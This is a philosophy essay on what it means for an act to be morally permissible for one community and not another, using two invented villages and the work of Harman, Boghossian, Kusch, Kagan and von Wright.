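# What it means for an act to be permissible for one community and not for another

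## What the relativist claims, and three ways to read it

Moral relativism is the view that no morality is universally valid, but some moralities are valid for particular communities. Velleman (2015), in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, describes these moralities as having "merely local validity". The opposite view, universalism, which some authors call absolutism, holds that at least some basic moral principles apply to everyone.

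Relativism starts from an old observation, that communities disagree about which acts are permissible. Herodotus, the fifth-century BC Greek historian, tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what payment they would accept to eat their dead fathers, and then asked some Indians who did eat theirs what payment they would accept to burn them. Both groups refused in horror. Relativism became a worked-out position much later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), philosophers before the twentieth century generally did not feel obliged to take a stand on it, and the main impetus came from anthropologists, above all Franz Boas and his students. Several prominent living and recent philosophers have defended it, and it has many critics.

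Relativists tend to express their view in sentences like "this is permissible for them, but not for us". It is surprisingly hard to work out what the word "for" contributes to such sentences.

Alder and Birch are two invented villages in the same valley, under a state law that does not settle whether an heir may sell inherited land without asking the siblings. In Alder the heir may do so, but in Birch the heir may not. If a brother in Alder complained about a sale, his neighbours would tell him that the land was the heir's to sell. In Birch, the neighbours would morally reproach the heir. The relativist says that selling without asking is permissible for Alder and not permissible for Birch.

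### Three claims that are not relativism

Descriptive relativism is an empirical thesis about how deep and widespread moral differences are. Applied to the villages, it means only that they hold different views. A universalist can accept this and still think that Birch is right about land and Alder is mistaken. Velleman rests the case for relativism on two observations, that people live by incompatible norms and that nobody has shown any one set of norms to be universally valid, but he grants that they prove nothing.

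Differences of circumstance are harder to separate from relativism because they can include differences of custom. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, starts with Jack, who must pay George ten dollars, and Mary, who need not. If Jack borrowed the money and Mary did not, a single principle covers them both: people should pay their debts. Similarly, Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France, yet both may be following one rule, to drive on the side that law and custom prescribe. The same could be true of Alder and Birch. Perhaps families in Birch farm their land in common, so a sale deprives a sister of her living, while siblings in Alder get their share in money when the parent dies. A universalist could then easily explain the difference: nobody anywhere may sell a sibling's livelihood without asking, but a sale would do that only in Birch.

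Harman's definition shuts such cases out. For relativism to be true, some pair of people and some moral demand must fit four clauses. Applied to the villages, where the demand is to ask one's siblings before selling, the clauses run:

1. The demand binds an heir in Birch.
2. It does not bind an heir in Alder.
3. Morality does make other demands on the heir in Alder.
4. No deeper demand binds both heirs and explains, from their different circumstances, why only one of them has to ask.

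Clause 3 excludes infants, whom a universalist may also regard as subject to no demands. Clause 4 separates relativism from the examples of debts and driving. Harman's claim is also weaker than a denial of universal morality, since it allows that some demands may bind everyone. For example, whether it is wrong to sell land could depend on the community, while murder could be wrong for everyone.

The third neighbour is nihilism, the view that nothing is morally right, wrong or permissible, universally or locally. A relativist who only denied universal morality would end up there, so she has to add the positive claim that Alder has a morality and that it is valid in Alder. As Kagan explains in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, if the code of your society forbids killing in self-defence, then on the relativist's view it is a fact that you are forbidden to kill in self-defence. Some people use "relativism"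 for the view that there are no facts about what anyone ought to do, since societies endorse different moralities. Kagan declines to use the word that way, and that view is better classed as nihilism.

### "Tall for" and the trouble with mores

The central chapter of *Foundations for Moral Relativism* uses height to illustrate how an act could be permissible in one village and not in the next, with no common rule to explain the difference. Someone who is tall for an Mbuti may not be tall for a Kikuyu (the Mbuti are a people of the Congo forest, the Kikuyu of Kenya), and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall without a comparison class. Even "tall for a human being" is relative to such a class, since a tall human is not tall for a giraffe. Harman had used the same comparison in 1978, with the example that George might be tall for a man but not for a basketball player.

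The general idea is that some sentences are elliptical, meaning that they leave out something they need before they can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism* describes "A is P" as short for "A is P in relation to C", where C is a culture, a framework or a system of beliefs. On this account, "selling without asking is permissible" is incomplete until someone specifies a village. Once someone does, the people of Alder and Birch can both be speaking the truth.

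Being tall for an Mbuti is a way of being tall. The relativist's positive claim would likewise have to be that being permissible for Alder is a way of being morally permissible, not just of being thought permissible.

One problem with the comparison to height is that a person can belong to two communities. George can be tall by one standard and not by another without any inconvenience. But an heir who was born in Alder and has married into Birch has to either sell or not sell, and a separate verdict for each village doesn't help her decide. Velleman avoids such cases by writing as if everyone belonged to exactly one community, an idealisation he openly says is false.

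The other, more serious difficulty is that "permissible for Alder" may lose the moral part of its meaning. "Tall for an Mbuti" keeps its physical meaning because height is physical whichever comparison class one picks. But "permissible for Alder" rests on mores, the ways of acting, feeling and judging that are usual and expected in a community. Mores include the choice of a fork and the height of a hemline, as Velleman notes, and a person can be justified in ignoring or defying them, whereas morality is not optional in that way.

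Suppose an ethnographer writes that heirs in Alder may sell without asking their siblings. A reader in Birch can agree and go on living as before, which is why Boghossian, in *Three Kinds of Relativism*, regards claims about what a code prohibits as no substitute for moral judgments. The ethnographer might add that heirs in Birch consult their siblings because they value solidarity or fear what the neighbours would do. This is still description, although it does give an heir who wants to stay on good terms with the village a kind of reason to ask. But an heir who is leaving for the city next week and does not care has no such reason, and the relativist needs a morality that binds her as well. The reason also depends on a norm that looks universal, that people should take the means to their ends. Relativism was meant to claim more than that this norm gives different results in different places.

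The ethnographer's sentence lacks normative force. A statement has normative force when it guides or binds the people it applies to, and does not merely report a fact. Relativists have to find that force in something local to a community.

### What a permission is

Discussions of relativism mostly use "wrong" as their example. "Permissible" is a stranger word, and some difficulties with "permissible for Alder" come from the concept of permission rather than from relativism.

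Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of the modern logic of norms, distinguished two senses of permission in *The Analysis of Norms*, a chapter of his *Norm and Action* (1963). An act is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it. It is strongly permitted if, roughly, whoever issues the norms has considered it and decided to allow it, or if the permission follows logically from other norms already issued. Von Wright had earlier treated permission as the absence of a prohibition, but gave that up because nobody can list every possible act. New kinds of act appear as skills and institutions change, and the norm-giver has no view about them yet. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) still starts from these two notions.

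Alder's permission to sell is strong, because people there say that the heir may sell, and they say so to those who object. Suppose a company offers to rent part of an inherited field for a wind turbine, and neither village has ever considered this or has a custom that covers it. Renting it out without asking is weakly permitted in both. If "permissible for Alder" had only the weak sense, it would be true of every act that no one in Alder has ever imagined, and we would learn very little about Alder's morality from it. Von Wright concluded that weak permissions are not norms at all.

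His distinction doesn't carry over directly to villages, because he defined it for prescriptions, which someone issues to someone else, and nobody issued the mores of Alder. Here "expressly allows" has to mean something looser, for example that people teach the permission to their children and appeal to it in quarrels.

Strong permissions also come in grades. The lowest is toleration, which means that Alder will not interfere with the sale. If Alder also prohibits the siblings from hindering it, the heir has what von Wright calls a right. If someone, such as the clerk who keeps the land register, is ordered to make the sale possible, the heir has a claim.

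Even a strong permission does not require anyone to act. The heir in Alder may sell the field without asking, but she may also ask first or keep it. As von Wright puts it, an authority can permit both doing a thing and not doing it, but cannot forbid both without contradiction. An heir in Birch breaks a rule if she sells without asking, whereas nothing an heir in Alder does with the land can break the permission. An heir who always asks follows the codes of both villages, so the codes do not conflict as they would if Alder required secrecy.

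Any force the permission has must therefore come from something other than directing the heir's choice. It settles whether she may sell, and it removes one ground for complaint by her siblings. If it amounts to a right, it also obliges them not to stand in her way.

### Three readings of "permissible for"

The "for" of benefit, as in "exercise is good for people" or "a new road might be good for Alder," needs to be set aside first. It is easily brought into discussions of relativism. Harman quotes William Frankena's formula about what is "right or good for one individual or society" and not for another. But selling without asking could be permissible in Alder even if the permission was bad for the village, because fields passed to absentee owners and the school closed. Relativists and universalists can investigate together whether a custom does a village good.

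That leaves three readings. Let S be the act of selling inherited land without asking the siblings, and let K be a community.

- The endorsement reading: "S is permissible for K" means that K's moral code, or K's people, allow S. Its form is *Allows(K, S)*.
- The members' reading: "S is permissible for K" means that each member of K is permitted to do S. Its form is *for every x, if x is a member of K, then Permitted(x, S)*.
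- The perspectival reading: "S is permissible for K" names a fact that guides action only when someone grasps it from inside K, as "permissible" or "permissible for us". Its form is *Permissible-for(K, S)*, which people in K grasp as *Permissible-for(us, S)*.

In the endorsement reading, a moral code is the set of moral standards that a person or community accepts or lives by, and the community's role is to hold or apply those standards. In the members' reading, the community only marks out which people the permission covers. An act can be permitted in either sense without being permitted in the other. Alder's code might allow S although no heir, in Alder or anywhere else, is really permitted to do it, as a universalist who sides with Birch believes. Or Alder's heirs might be permitted to sell although their neighbours have stopped allowing it.

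The perspectival reading depends on two ideas from the philosophy of language. An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "us" whose reference depends on who says it, where and when. A mode of presentation is a way of grasping or expressing a fact, and one fact can have several. A passenger may know all morning that her ferry leaves at noon, yet stay in the café until she realizes that it is leaving now. At noon, these are two ways of grasping the same fact, but only the second makes her get up. Velleman proposes that "permissible for Alder" and "permissible for us", said in Alder, are related in the same way.

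On any of the three readings, we can also ask whose standards settle a moral judgment: those of the person who acts, the person who judges, or the person who evaluates the judgment. In *Two Kinds of Moral Relativism*, Tilley (1995) wants writers to take more seriously a distinction that also applies across the readings, between claims about which demands people are subject to and claims about moral judgments. Harman's four clauses are claims about demands, because they concern what binds the two heirs and not what anybody means by "wrong".

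### Four tests

A reading has to do several things at once if it is to give the relativist what she wants.

The relativist cannot explain the difference between the villages by a universal rule. Table manners show how easily such a rule can produce local differences. Boghossian points out that slurping noodles is polite in Tokyo and rude elsewhere, and nobody finds this puzzling, because people everywhere accept that in such matters one ought to do what the local community finds appropriate. If Alder and Birch differ only because all heirs ought to follow the land customs of the place where they live, then the universalist is right. Velleman accepts that the relativist cannot appeal to a universal obligation to conform to local mores.

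Applying this test to every general statement would be unfair, though. A reading fails the test when it needs a moral rule that binds the people of both villages. Harman considers the objection that a general principle must explain why the heir in Birch is subject to a demand and the heir in Alder is not, and that this principle will turn out to be a shared moral demand. He thinks that the objection fails and that relativism is coherent. A general truth about which people are subject to which demands need not be a demand on anyone.

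The claim must also keep its normative force. Birch's prohibition must bind even an heir who does not care what the neighbours think. Alder's heir must be able to rely on the permission when she wonders whether she may sell, and her brother must take it into account when he wants to object. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the ban on universal rules. The quickest way to give a local custom some force is to appeal to a universal rule, which is most easily avoided by going back to reporting the custom.

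People can also be mistaken about what their community allows. A single heir in Alder can misremember the village's rules. The harder case is one in which most of the village is wrong, or in which what passes for its morality is only what some people get away with. *Styles of Moral Relativism*, a critical history of the idea, discusses *tsujigiri*, the supposed custom among medieval Japanese samurai of testing a sword by cutting down a passer-by chosen at random. This may not have been permissible even in their own community. The philosophers Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams both doubted that the people at risk had ever approved of it, and where a practice survives because its victims cannot object, its survival is poor evidence of what the community endorses. Alder may have a milder version of the problem if it is always eldest sons who sell and younger sisters who put up with it.

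Reform raises the same issue. In a talk on relativism, Boghossian remarks that hardly anyone can think of the abolition of slavery as a mere change of preference, like going off a flavour of ice cream. If a reading implies that a community could never have been mistaken, it is hard to explain what the abolitionists were right about.

Finally, a reading should explain what happens when communities seem to disagree. When someone from Birch tells someone from Alder that it is wrong to sell without asking, both think they disagree. Yet if one means "wrong for Birch" and the other replies "not wrong for Alder", both statements can be true, and it is unclear what they disagreed about. A reading can pass this test without holding that the two villages contradict each other. Velleman, for example, denies that communities dispute any single proposition, but holds that they still have a practical disagreement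 about what to do. A reading that denies the contradiction must still explain why the villagers seemed to contradict each other, and whether they have any reason to keep arguing.

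## Permissible because the community endorses it

"Selling without asking is permissible for Alder" may simply mean that Alder's moral code allows it. This endorsement reading is attractive because anyone can find out whether the sentence is true by living in Alder for a while, and because both villages are right about their own codes. It also does not require the relativist to believe in moral facts that exist apart from what people accept. Many people find such facts mysterious because it is unclear where they would come from or how anyone could know about them.

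In *Relativism about Morality*, Boghossian calls the resulting view "thoroughgoing relativism" and regards it as the most common kind. The relativist no longer says that an act is right, only that it is right relative to some moral code, and adds that no code is more privileged than any other. Without this addition, the relativist could still use a single standard, like someone who measures all motion from the centre of the Earth or judges every village by Birch's code.

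On this account, a code is a set of general propositions, and it allows an act if they imply that the act is permissible. For example, if Alder's code contains the proposition that heirs may sell what they inherit, it allows the heir to the top field to sell it.

The villagers need not have any of this in mind. Boghossian, in *What is Relativism?*, points out that nobody before Einstein meant "simultaneous relative to a frame of reference" by "simultaneous". Similarly, people who call a theft wrong do not mean "wrong relative to a code". He adds that a thesis about meaning would be too weak for the relativist, since our moral words might all refer to codes even if there were also absolute moral facts that we had never learned to talk about. He therefore treats relativism as a proposal for reform, which holds that plain moral judgments are untrue and that we should replace them with judgments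 about codes.

### Whether a report about a code can guide anyone

Boghossian's main objection is that the replacements are no longer moral judgments. Applied to the two villages, his argument has five steps:

1. No act is permissible or wrong apart from a moral code. (This is the relativist's own starting point.)
2. We should therefore stop saying that selling without asking is permissible, and say only that Alder's code allows it and Birch's code does not.
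3. People can accept both of these statements whatever they themselves think about selling without asking.
4. A statement that people can accept whatever they think about an act does not tell anyone whether they may do it. It is only a description.
5. Someone who makes only descriptive statements has given up moral judgment, just as a nihilist has.

*The Maze of Moral Relativism* (Boghossian 2011) uses the example of eating beef. Calling it wrong is a normative claim, but saying that the Hindu moral code forbids it only describes Hinduism, and someone who eats beef can agree. *Relativism about Morality* uses the example of educating girls, which is right according to Boghossian's moral code and wrong according to the Taliban's. A Taliban supporter can accept both of these claims. He and Boghossian would then agree about everything the relativist allows them to say, but still disagree about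 whether girls should go to school.

The same thing can happen inside one village. Suppose a man in Alder objects to his sister's plan to sell their father's field, and she replies that the village's code allows it. He may answer that he knows what the code allows, but still wants to know whether she may sell the field.

Step 3 looks secure, so the argument depends mostly on step 4, which Boghossian supports in two ways. In *What is Relativism?* he observes that a person with no motivation to avoid stealing a car could agree that the theft is wrong in relation to some code. But such a person might also agree that the theft is simply wrong, and steal the car anyway, so a statement's failure to motivate someone does not show that it is merely descriptive. The argument about beef is better because it concerns people's opinions of the act instead of their motives. A person who thinks there is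 nothing wrong with eating beef can accept the statement about the Hindu code and keep her opinion, but she cannot accept that eating beef is wrong without changing her mind.

A relativist could still resist step 4 by comparing morality with law. Even an anarchist can agree that French law requires residents to pay income tax, and nobody infers from this that French law makes no demands on residents. Likewise, the relativist might say, everyone can accept that Alder's code allows the sale because this is an ordinary fact, and for people in Alder, being permitted consists only in that fact. This position is consistent, but it does not explain why people in Alder should treat the fact any differently than an interested visitor would. Fear of the neighbours would again give them only a prudential reason, and a duty on everyone to follow local custom would be a universal rule. Velleman's answer,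 that such a fact guides people only when they grasp it from inside the community, belongs to the perspectival reading.

Step 5 depends on what else the relativist is allowed to say. Boghossian notes that when people stopped believing in witches, they stopped talking about them rather than becoming relativists about them. The exceptions were descriptions of what the people of Salem had believed or what children dress up as at Halloween. A relativist who talks only about codes treats "permissible" the same way. She may be right to do so. The argument's conclusion is only that anyone who wants to go on making moral judgments has to accept at least some absolute moral facts, not that such facts exist.

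The obvious repair is to mention that the speaker accepts the code, as in "according to Alder's code, which I accept, heirs may sell without asking." Boghossian thinks this merely adds a description of the speaker's mind. Kusch, in *Boghossian on Epistemological and Moral Relativism*, a detailed defence of relativism, thinks Boghossian underestimates what acceptance involves. Accepting someone as an equal, for example, requires acknowledging her as an equal as well as believing that she is one. Kusch also thinks people sometimes use moral words to express approval of a code rather than to talk about it, and he writes words used this way in capitals. Someone who says that it is WRONG of Otto to hit Mary criticises Otto and expresses approval of a code that forbids what he did. That approval comes with dispositions to follow the code and to try to convince others of it. Someone who says that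 it is not WRONG refuses to criticise Otto.

This refusal fits permissions well. When the neighbours in Alder turn away the brother's complaint, they are refusing to criticise the heir, not describing anything. But on this account the force of what they say comes from their own approval, and the words "for Alder" no longer add to it. They could just as well say that the sale is PERMISSIBLE. A visitor from Birch who disapproves of the code cannot say this, and when she says that the sale is permissible for Alder, she is describing the village again. Kusch himself says that the expressive sentence and the relativised one differ in meaning. The relativist wanted a single sentence that both the neighbours and the visitor could assert and that kept its moral force, but Kusch divides these two features between two sentences.

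### Frames of reference and phlogiston

Relativists have often taken physics as their model, since physicists found that some apparently absolute facts were relative and kept talking about them. In Einstein's thought experiment, a man in the middle of a moving railway car sends one beam of light towards the front wall and another towards the back. For him, the beams arrive simultaneously. For an observer on the platform, the beam going backwards arrives first, because the back wall is moving towards it. Neither frame of reference is more correct than the other, so two events can be simultaneous only relative to a frame.

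Chemists once believed that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. When they found that no such substance existed, nobody proposed to keep it in a relativised form. Boghossian explains that this would have made no sense, because "phlogiston according to theory T" is not a kind of phlogiston. The phrase only describes the content of theory T. Simultaneity relative to a frame of reference, by contrast, is a kind of simultaneity, and it plays much the same role in physics as absolute simultaneity was meant to play.

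Boghossian argues that relativising fails in morality because of what we relativise to, not because moral claims are normative. Relativising also fails for phlogiston, which is not a normative notion. A moral code is a conception of right and wrong, whereas a frame of reference is not anybody's opinion about motion, so moving from "permissible" to "permissible according to Alder's code" changes the subject from what heirs may do to what Alder's villagers think heirs may do. Relativising to the circumstances of the act would keep the original subject, but it would require a rule for everyone about which circumstances matter.

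As Boghossian explains in *What is Relativism?*, the sentences differ in structure. "According to Alder's code, selling without asking is permissible" contains the whole original claim inside a report, much as "according to Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes lived on Baker Street" contains a claim about Holmes. "The Earth moves relative to the Sun" instead replaces the claim that the Earth simply moves with the claim that the Earth and the Sun stand in a certain relation.

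Harman originally built his own relativism on the comparison with Einstein. In *Moral Relativism Is Moral Realism* (Harman, 2015), he instead regards relativism as a version of moral realism, on which moralities are real in something like the way languages are. He no longer thinks relativism is best formulated as a claim about the logical form of moral judgments.

Languages make a better model than phlogiston. The grammar of Mexican Spanish depends on the minds of its speakers, but being grammatical in Mexican Spanish is still a way of being grammatical, not just being grammatical according to someone's theory. If Alder's morality resembles its dialect, "permissible in Alder" might likewise be a kind of permissibility, even though it depends on what people there think and do. The objection about description remains, though. A tourist can learn which sentences are grammatical in Spanish without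 gaining any reason to speak it, and even a native speaker who breaks a rule of grammar has usually done nothing worse than speak oddly.

### What a code contains

It is also unclear what "may" means inside the code. If Alder's code contains the proposition that heirs may sell without asking, this could mean simply that they may, or that they may according to some code.

If it is the plain claim, the relativist must hold that Alder's code is untrue, because she holds that plain moral claims are untrue and the code's general principles are plain moral claims. Kagan reaches a similar result without assuming that all plain moral claims are untrue. A principle such as "lying is forbidden" seems to apply to everyone, not just to the society that accepts it. If relativism is true, and one society's code permits white lies while another's forbids them, then each code is mistaken about the members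 of the other society. Only principles that all codes share avoid this result.

It would be odd for a villager to go on living by a code she believed to be false. Perhaps she can accept the code without believing it, as some philosophers of science think we can accept a theory and reason with it without taking it to be true. Boghossian is suspicious of that distinction. He also asks why, even if it is sound, someone who thinks all codes are equally false should be motivated to follow one rather than another.

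Boghossian also argues that calling a prohibition false brings back absolute morality. If it is false that slavery is prohibited, then on the usual understanding of these words slavery is permitted, and that is an absolute moral fact. He grants that some philosophers deny this link between prohibition and permission, but he thinks it would be odd if relativism depended on denying it. Von Wright's distinction between weak and strong permission makes the argument less troubling. If no prohibition on slavery is valid, then slavery is weakly permitted, meaning only that nothing forbids it, and a nihilist would say the same. It does not follow that slavery is strongly permitted, meaning that something expressly allows it, and only a strong permission would be a norm.

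Suppose instead that the "may" in Alder's code is relativised, so that the code contains the proposition that heirs may sell according to Alder's code. To find out what this means, we have to consult the code, where we find the same proposition again, and we never reach anything that allows a sale. Boghossian says that, on this view, a plain moral claim is like the fragment "Tom is taller than ...". If every principle in a code is a fragment that only a code can complete, the code never amounts to a conception of right and wrong.

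Kagan describes another kind of relativisation, which avoids the regress. Perhaps "white lies are permissible" is short for "white lies are permissible for members of this society". The added words limit whom the principle covers but don't change the meaning of "permissible". But then the code makes a plain claim about what those people may do, which is the members' reading rather than the endorsement reading.

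Kusch holds that ordinary moral claims are clear enough to use as they stand, unlike fragments such as "Tom is taller than ...". Someone who says that Otto was wrong to hit Mary has usually not considered whether her morality is the only valid one. The absolutist would complete her claim by adding that it is, and the relativist by adding that it is one of many. Kusch's relativist replaces "morally wrong" with the predicate "morally-wrong-according-to-our-moral-code", which applies to more or less the same acts. People learned as children which acts to call "wrong", so they can apply the new predicate without first working out what their code contains.

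Kusch admits that he would need extensive empirical research to show that ordinary people are neutral between relativism and absolutism. His answer to the regress, though, depends mainly on the claim that people in Alder can recognise an acceptable sale without first consulting a set of propositions. They surely can, but if they learned to do this from their upbringing, it is no longer clear why anyone should describe the code as a set of propositions.

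Boghossian has several objections to the proposal that a code is a set of commands, which are neither true nor false. One that matters especially for permissions is that a command requires something, and it is hard to see how it could merely allow something. "If the car isn't yours, don't scratch it," for example, requires the hearer to leave the car alone. A code made of commands could still protect the heir in Alder by ordering her siblings not to hinder the sale, which would give her what von Wright calls a right. But it could not contain a simple permission to sell. If Alder tolerated the sale without protecting it, its code would look just like that of a village where nobody had ever thought of selling land.

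### Morality as a game

Harman has another response, which compares moralities to games such as football and baseball. It comes from a 2013 passage that Boghossian quotes and discusses in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*. A game often has several versions with slightly different rules, and whether a player deserves a penalty depends on which version the players are playing. They can state some of the rules but could not describe them completely. To take part in a game or a morality is, roughly, to be disposed or committed to acting in certain ways.

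If this is right, Alder's morality is a practice that people can describe more or less accurately, not mainly a set of propositions, so there is no text in which the word "may" could start a regress. Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva, who are critics of relativism, object that people could not set up such a practice without already having moral concepts. A group can invent football and then name it, but people who negotiate over whether an act is wrong must already understand "wrong" and know how to apply it.

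Boghossian, who agrees with their general case against relativism, defends Harman on this point. People can establish a norm without words, and so without negotiating over moral propositions, by punishing those who do a certain act, teaching children not to do it, and encouraging anger or resentment towards those who do. Languages must have started in a similar way, since nobody could have used a language to agree on the conventions of the first one.

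He argues that even if people did need moral concepts beforehand, those concepts would not settle which norms they adopted. Understanding "wrong" means understanding its role in criticism, blame and resentment, which does not require any particular belief about which acts are wrong. The concept of wrongness does not exclude any norm, and he finds it ironic that this gives the founders of a morality more freedom than the inventors of football, who must design a game in which players hardly use their hands.

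Boghossian's examples are prohibitions, and explaining a permission takes a little more. Nobody in Alder punishes an heir who sells without asking, but nobody punishes people for whistling in the fields either, and that may only be because the question has never come up. The permission to sell is strong because of how people treat those who object. If the brother kept complaining about the sale, they might start to disapprove of him. A strong permission can therefore exist as a practice, so the endorsement reading explains permission better than a list of commands could.

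The comparison with games is less helpful for explaining normative force. "That was a foul" guides a footballer because she is playing football, while a spectator can agree that it was a foul without having to act. The player is also usually free to stop playing. An heir who grew up in Birch never decided to adopt its morality, and Birch's prohibition is supposed to bind her even if she no longer cares about it. Harman's word "committed" may suggest an answer, since a person who is committed to a practice already has some reason to follow its rules. But that reason comes from her commitment rather than from the statement that Birch's code forbids the sale, so this answer doesn't cover the heir who has lost her commitment and is about to leave for the city.

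### Whether the village can be wrong

Suppose a woman in Alder argues that heirs ought to ask their siblings. On the endorsement reading, her claim seems false, because "permissible for Alder" means that Alder's code allows the sale, and it does. Kagan raises this problem for a related view, that people ought to follow their own society's code and that no such code can be mistaken. He considers two replies.

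Perhaps the reformer is correcting a misunderstanding. Speakers of a language can be widely mistaken about its grammar even though the grammar depends on them, and something similar could happen in Alder. Suppose everyone there accepts that nobody should lose a home without being consulted, but nobody has noticed how often people lose their homes this way when an heir sells. The code may then forbid some sales that the villagers tolerate. They can make this mistake because a code can have consequences that the people who accept it have not worked out. The mistake would be harder to explain if "permissible for Alder" meant only that people in Alder do not object to the sale.

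But the reformer may think the code itself is wrong. Kagan's other reply is that she can succeed even though her claim is false when she begins. If she appeals to other values the villagers share and changes enough minds, the code will change, making her claim true. Ungrammatical expressions can become grammatical in the same way. Kagan thinks many relativists will be comfortable with this.

However, the endorsement reading has trouble accounting for moral reform. It implies that an abolitionist in a slave-owning society says something false when she calls slavery wrong, until enough people agree with her and their agreement makes it true. It is hard to see what reason she could give them at the start. She cannot say that they should abandon slavery because it is wrong, since on this reading it is not yet wrong for them. If the society has no other values she can appeal to, she can only try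 to change what people feel.

The endorsement reading also fits badly with how defenders of a code think. Asked why they allow the sale, the neighbours in Alder might answer that the heir has worked the land, or that the other siblings have had their share. They would not answer that the sale is permissible because they allow it. Yet on this reading, there is nothing more to the sale being permissible for Alder than their allowing it.

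### Acts that nobody has considered

The wind-turbine company's offer creates a different problem, because it is unclear whether either village's code allows an heir to rent out the land without asking.

Kagan briefly discusses what a relativist could say about questions on which a society lacks enough agreement to fix its code. His two suggestions also apply to questions that nobody has considered. First, the relativist could say that the society's morality does not cover the question. In Alder, renting out the field would then be neither permissible nor impermissible, which does not help an heir who has to reply to the company by Friday. Second, the relativist could say that whatever the code does not forbid is permissible. This gives the heir an answer, but only a weak permission, which she would also have in Birch.

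The principle that everything not forbidden is permissible also has no clear source. If it only defines weak permission, it is harmless but does not show that the village endorses anything. If it is part of Alder's code, another village might have the opposite principle and expect people to ask the elders before doing anything new. If it is a moral principle that applies to every community whatever its code, the relativist has accepted a universal permission.

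Perhaps the codes cover more than they state. If Alder allows an heir to sell a field outright, it may also allow her to rent out a corner of it, depending on which general principle the village accepts. "Heirs may do as they like with their land" covers the turbine, but "heirs may sell their land" does not. Past sales are consistent with both principles, and the villagers may never have had a reason to choose between them.

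Harman's emphasis on dispositions helps a relativist with acts that a community has never considered. Even if nobody in Alder has thought about turbines, there may be a fact about how the villagers would react if an heir rented out a field for one. We could then say that the code allows an act if the villagers would not object on hearing of it. But people often react badly to new things at first and change their minds later, so whether they would object depends a good deal on how much they know and how long they have had to think.

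### What a better-informed village would accept

This suggests a more ambitious version of the endorsement reading. "Permissible for Alder" could mean that the people of Alder would allow the act if they were better informed. The idea resembles an older theory, on which moral truths depend on the judgments of an ideal observer. Harman counts at least one such theory as a kind of relativism. According to *Moral Relativism and Moral Realism* (1984), his example is someone who calls an act wrong and means that he would feel an obligation to avoid it if he were "normal, impartial, and fully informed". A version for communities would replace the individual speaker with the village and ask what it would allow. (It would also have to explain how a divided village can be said to accept anything.)

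Idealisation helps when a community is mistaken or has no view on a question. If the people of Alder allow sales because they falsely believe that every sibling receives a fair share in money, then their present code may allow something that is not permissible for Alder. The woman who wants to reform the village can be right before she has convinced anyone. For the heir with the offer from the company, the question is what her neighbours would think if they understood how turbines affect the surrounding land, and that question might have an answer.

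How much idealisation helps depends on what it includes. If the villagers receive only more factual information, they may keep any prejudice that does not rest on a factual mistake. The eldest sons of Alder might learn exactly how much their sisters lose from each sale and go on selling. To rule this out, we could also require the idealised villagers to be impartial. But if the people of both villages had to give equal weight to everyone's interests, they might well arrive at the same rule about land. Then the difference the relativist wanted to explain would disappear, and the rule's authority would come more from impartiality than from Alder's endorsement. Requiring the villagers to judge correctly would be worse still, because we would need to know what is permissible before we could say what they would allow. Boghossian, who discusses his doubts about ideal-judge theories only briefly,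 thinks it very difficult to state one that isn't empty, but he does not claim that anyone has definitively refuted them.

Idealising the code does not make its normative force easier to explain. "Alder would allow this if its people were better informed" is a claim about what people would think under different conditions, and a visitor who disapproves of the sale can accept it as readily as she accepts a claim about Alder's present code. The heir could ask why she should be guided by her neighbours' hypothetical views, which may differ from their actual ones. If the relativist answers that everyone ought to follow the informed judgment of their own community, that answer relies on a universal rule. The relativist could instead answer that people in Alder already respect informed judgment. The idealised code would then get its authority from something they accept now, and the heir could ask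 why she should be guided by that.

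## Permissible because its members are permitted to do it

People who say that selling without asking is permissible for Alder may be talking about Alder's people rather than its code. On the members' reading, each member is permitted, in the plain moral sense, to sell without asking. "For Alder" identifies who has the permission, as "for residents" does on a parking sign.

This reading keeps the normative force that a report about a code seems to lose. A visitor from Birch who agrees that heirs in Alder are permitted to sell without asking can't still think that an heir there did wrong by doing so. The brother who knew what the code allowed, but still wanted to know whether his sister may sell, also gets an answer. She may, because she is an heir in Alder and every heir there may sell.

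### What each villager may do and what the village may do

"Permissible for Alder" could also mean that Alder may do something as a body. Suppose the village owns a common pasture, which a village meeting can vote to sell. Alder may then sell the pasture, although no member may sell it on their own. By contrast, each heir may sell her own inherited field, but the meeting may not sell it for her. So *Permitted(K, S)* neither implies nor follows from *for every x, if x is a member of K, then Permitted(x, S)*.

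Saying that an act is right "for a society" can easily leave unclear whether the society or its individual members may do it. Velleman's phrase in *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, "wrongness-for-members-of-x", is clearer because it concerns individuals. An heir wondering whether to sell needs to know what she may do, and she can't learn that from a permission that only the village meeting can use.

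### The rule that everyone should follow local custom

A universalist can accept the members' reading, so it is not enough for relativism. If she thinks that heirs everywhere may sell what they inherit, she will agree that each member of Alder may do so. She will say the same about Birch, and add that people there are wrong to reproach anyone for it. The relativist therefore has to say that heirs in Birch may not sell without asking, and that the difference has something to do with which village they belong to, and then explain why that should matter.

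One explanation is that everyone ought to follow the customs of their community, as people do with table manners. Boghossian thinks a parent's remark that slurping noodles is rude "here" gives a child a reason to stop only because of the rule "When in Rome, do as the Romans do".

Boghossian grants that someone could propose a similar rule for morality, that on some morally sensitive questions people ought to do whatever comes most naturally to the community they are in. Under this rule, the permission would depend on which community the heir is in, whereas on the members' reading it depends on which community she belongs to. The proposal is coherent, but a relativist who accepts it can no longer complain that universal moral facts are mysterious, since she claims to know one herself. Boghossian also finds the rule morally implausible, since people should adapt their table manners to local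 practice but not their views on how to treat children or the sick.

A defender could reply that one mysterious rule is better than a hundred. That is a reason to prefer a short list of universal rules, but it doesn't make the view relativism. The philosopher Richard Brandt formulated the principle that an act is wrong for someone if the principles her society recognises imply that it is wrong. Harman finds this implausible, and doubts that it is even a version of relativism, because it looks like a universal moral principle. Critics have often attributed such a principle to relativists and then pointed out that it contradicts their denial of universal principles. Harman answers that relativists need not hold it.

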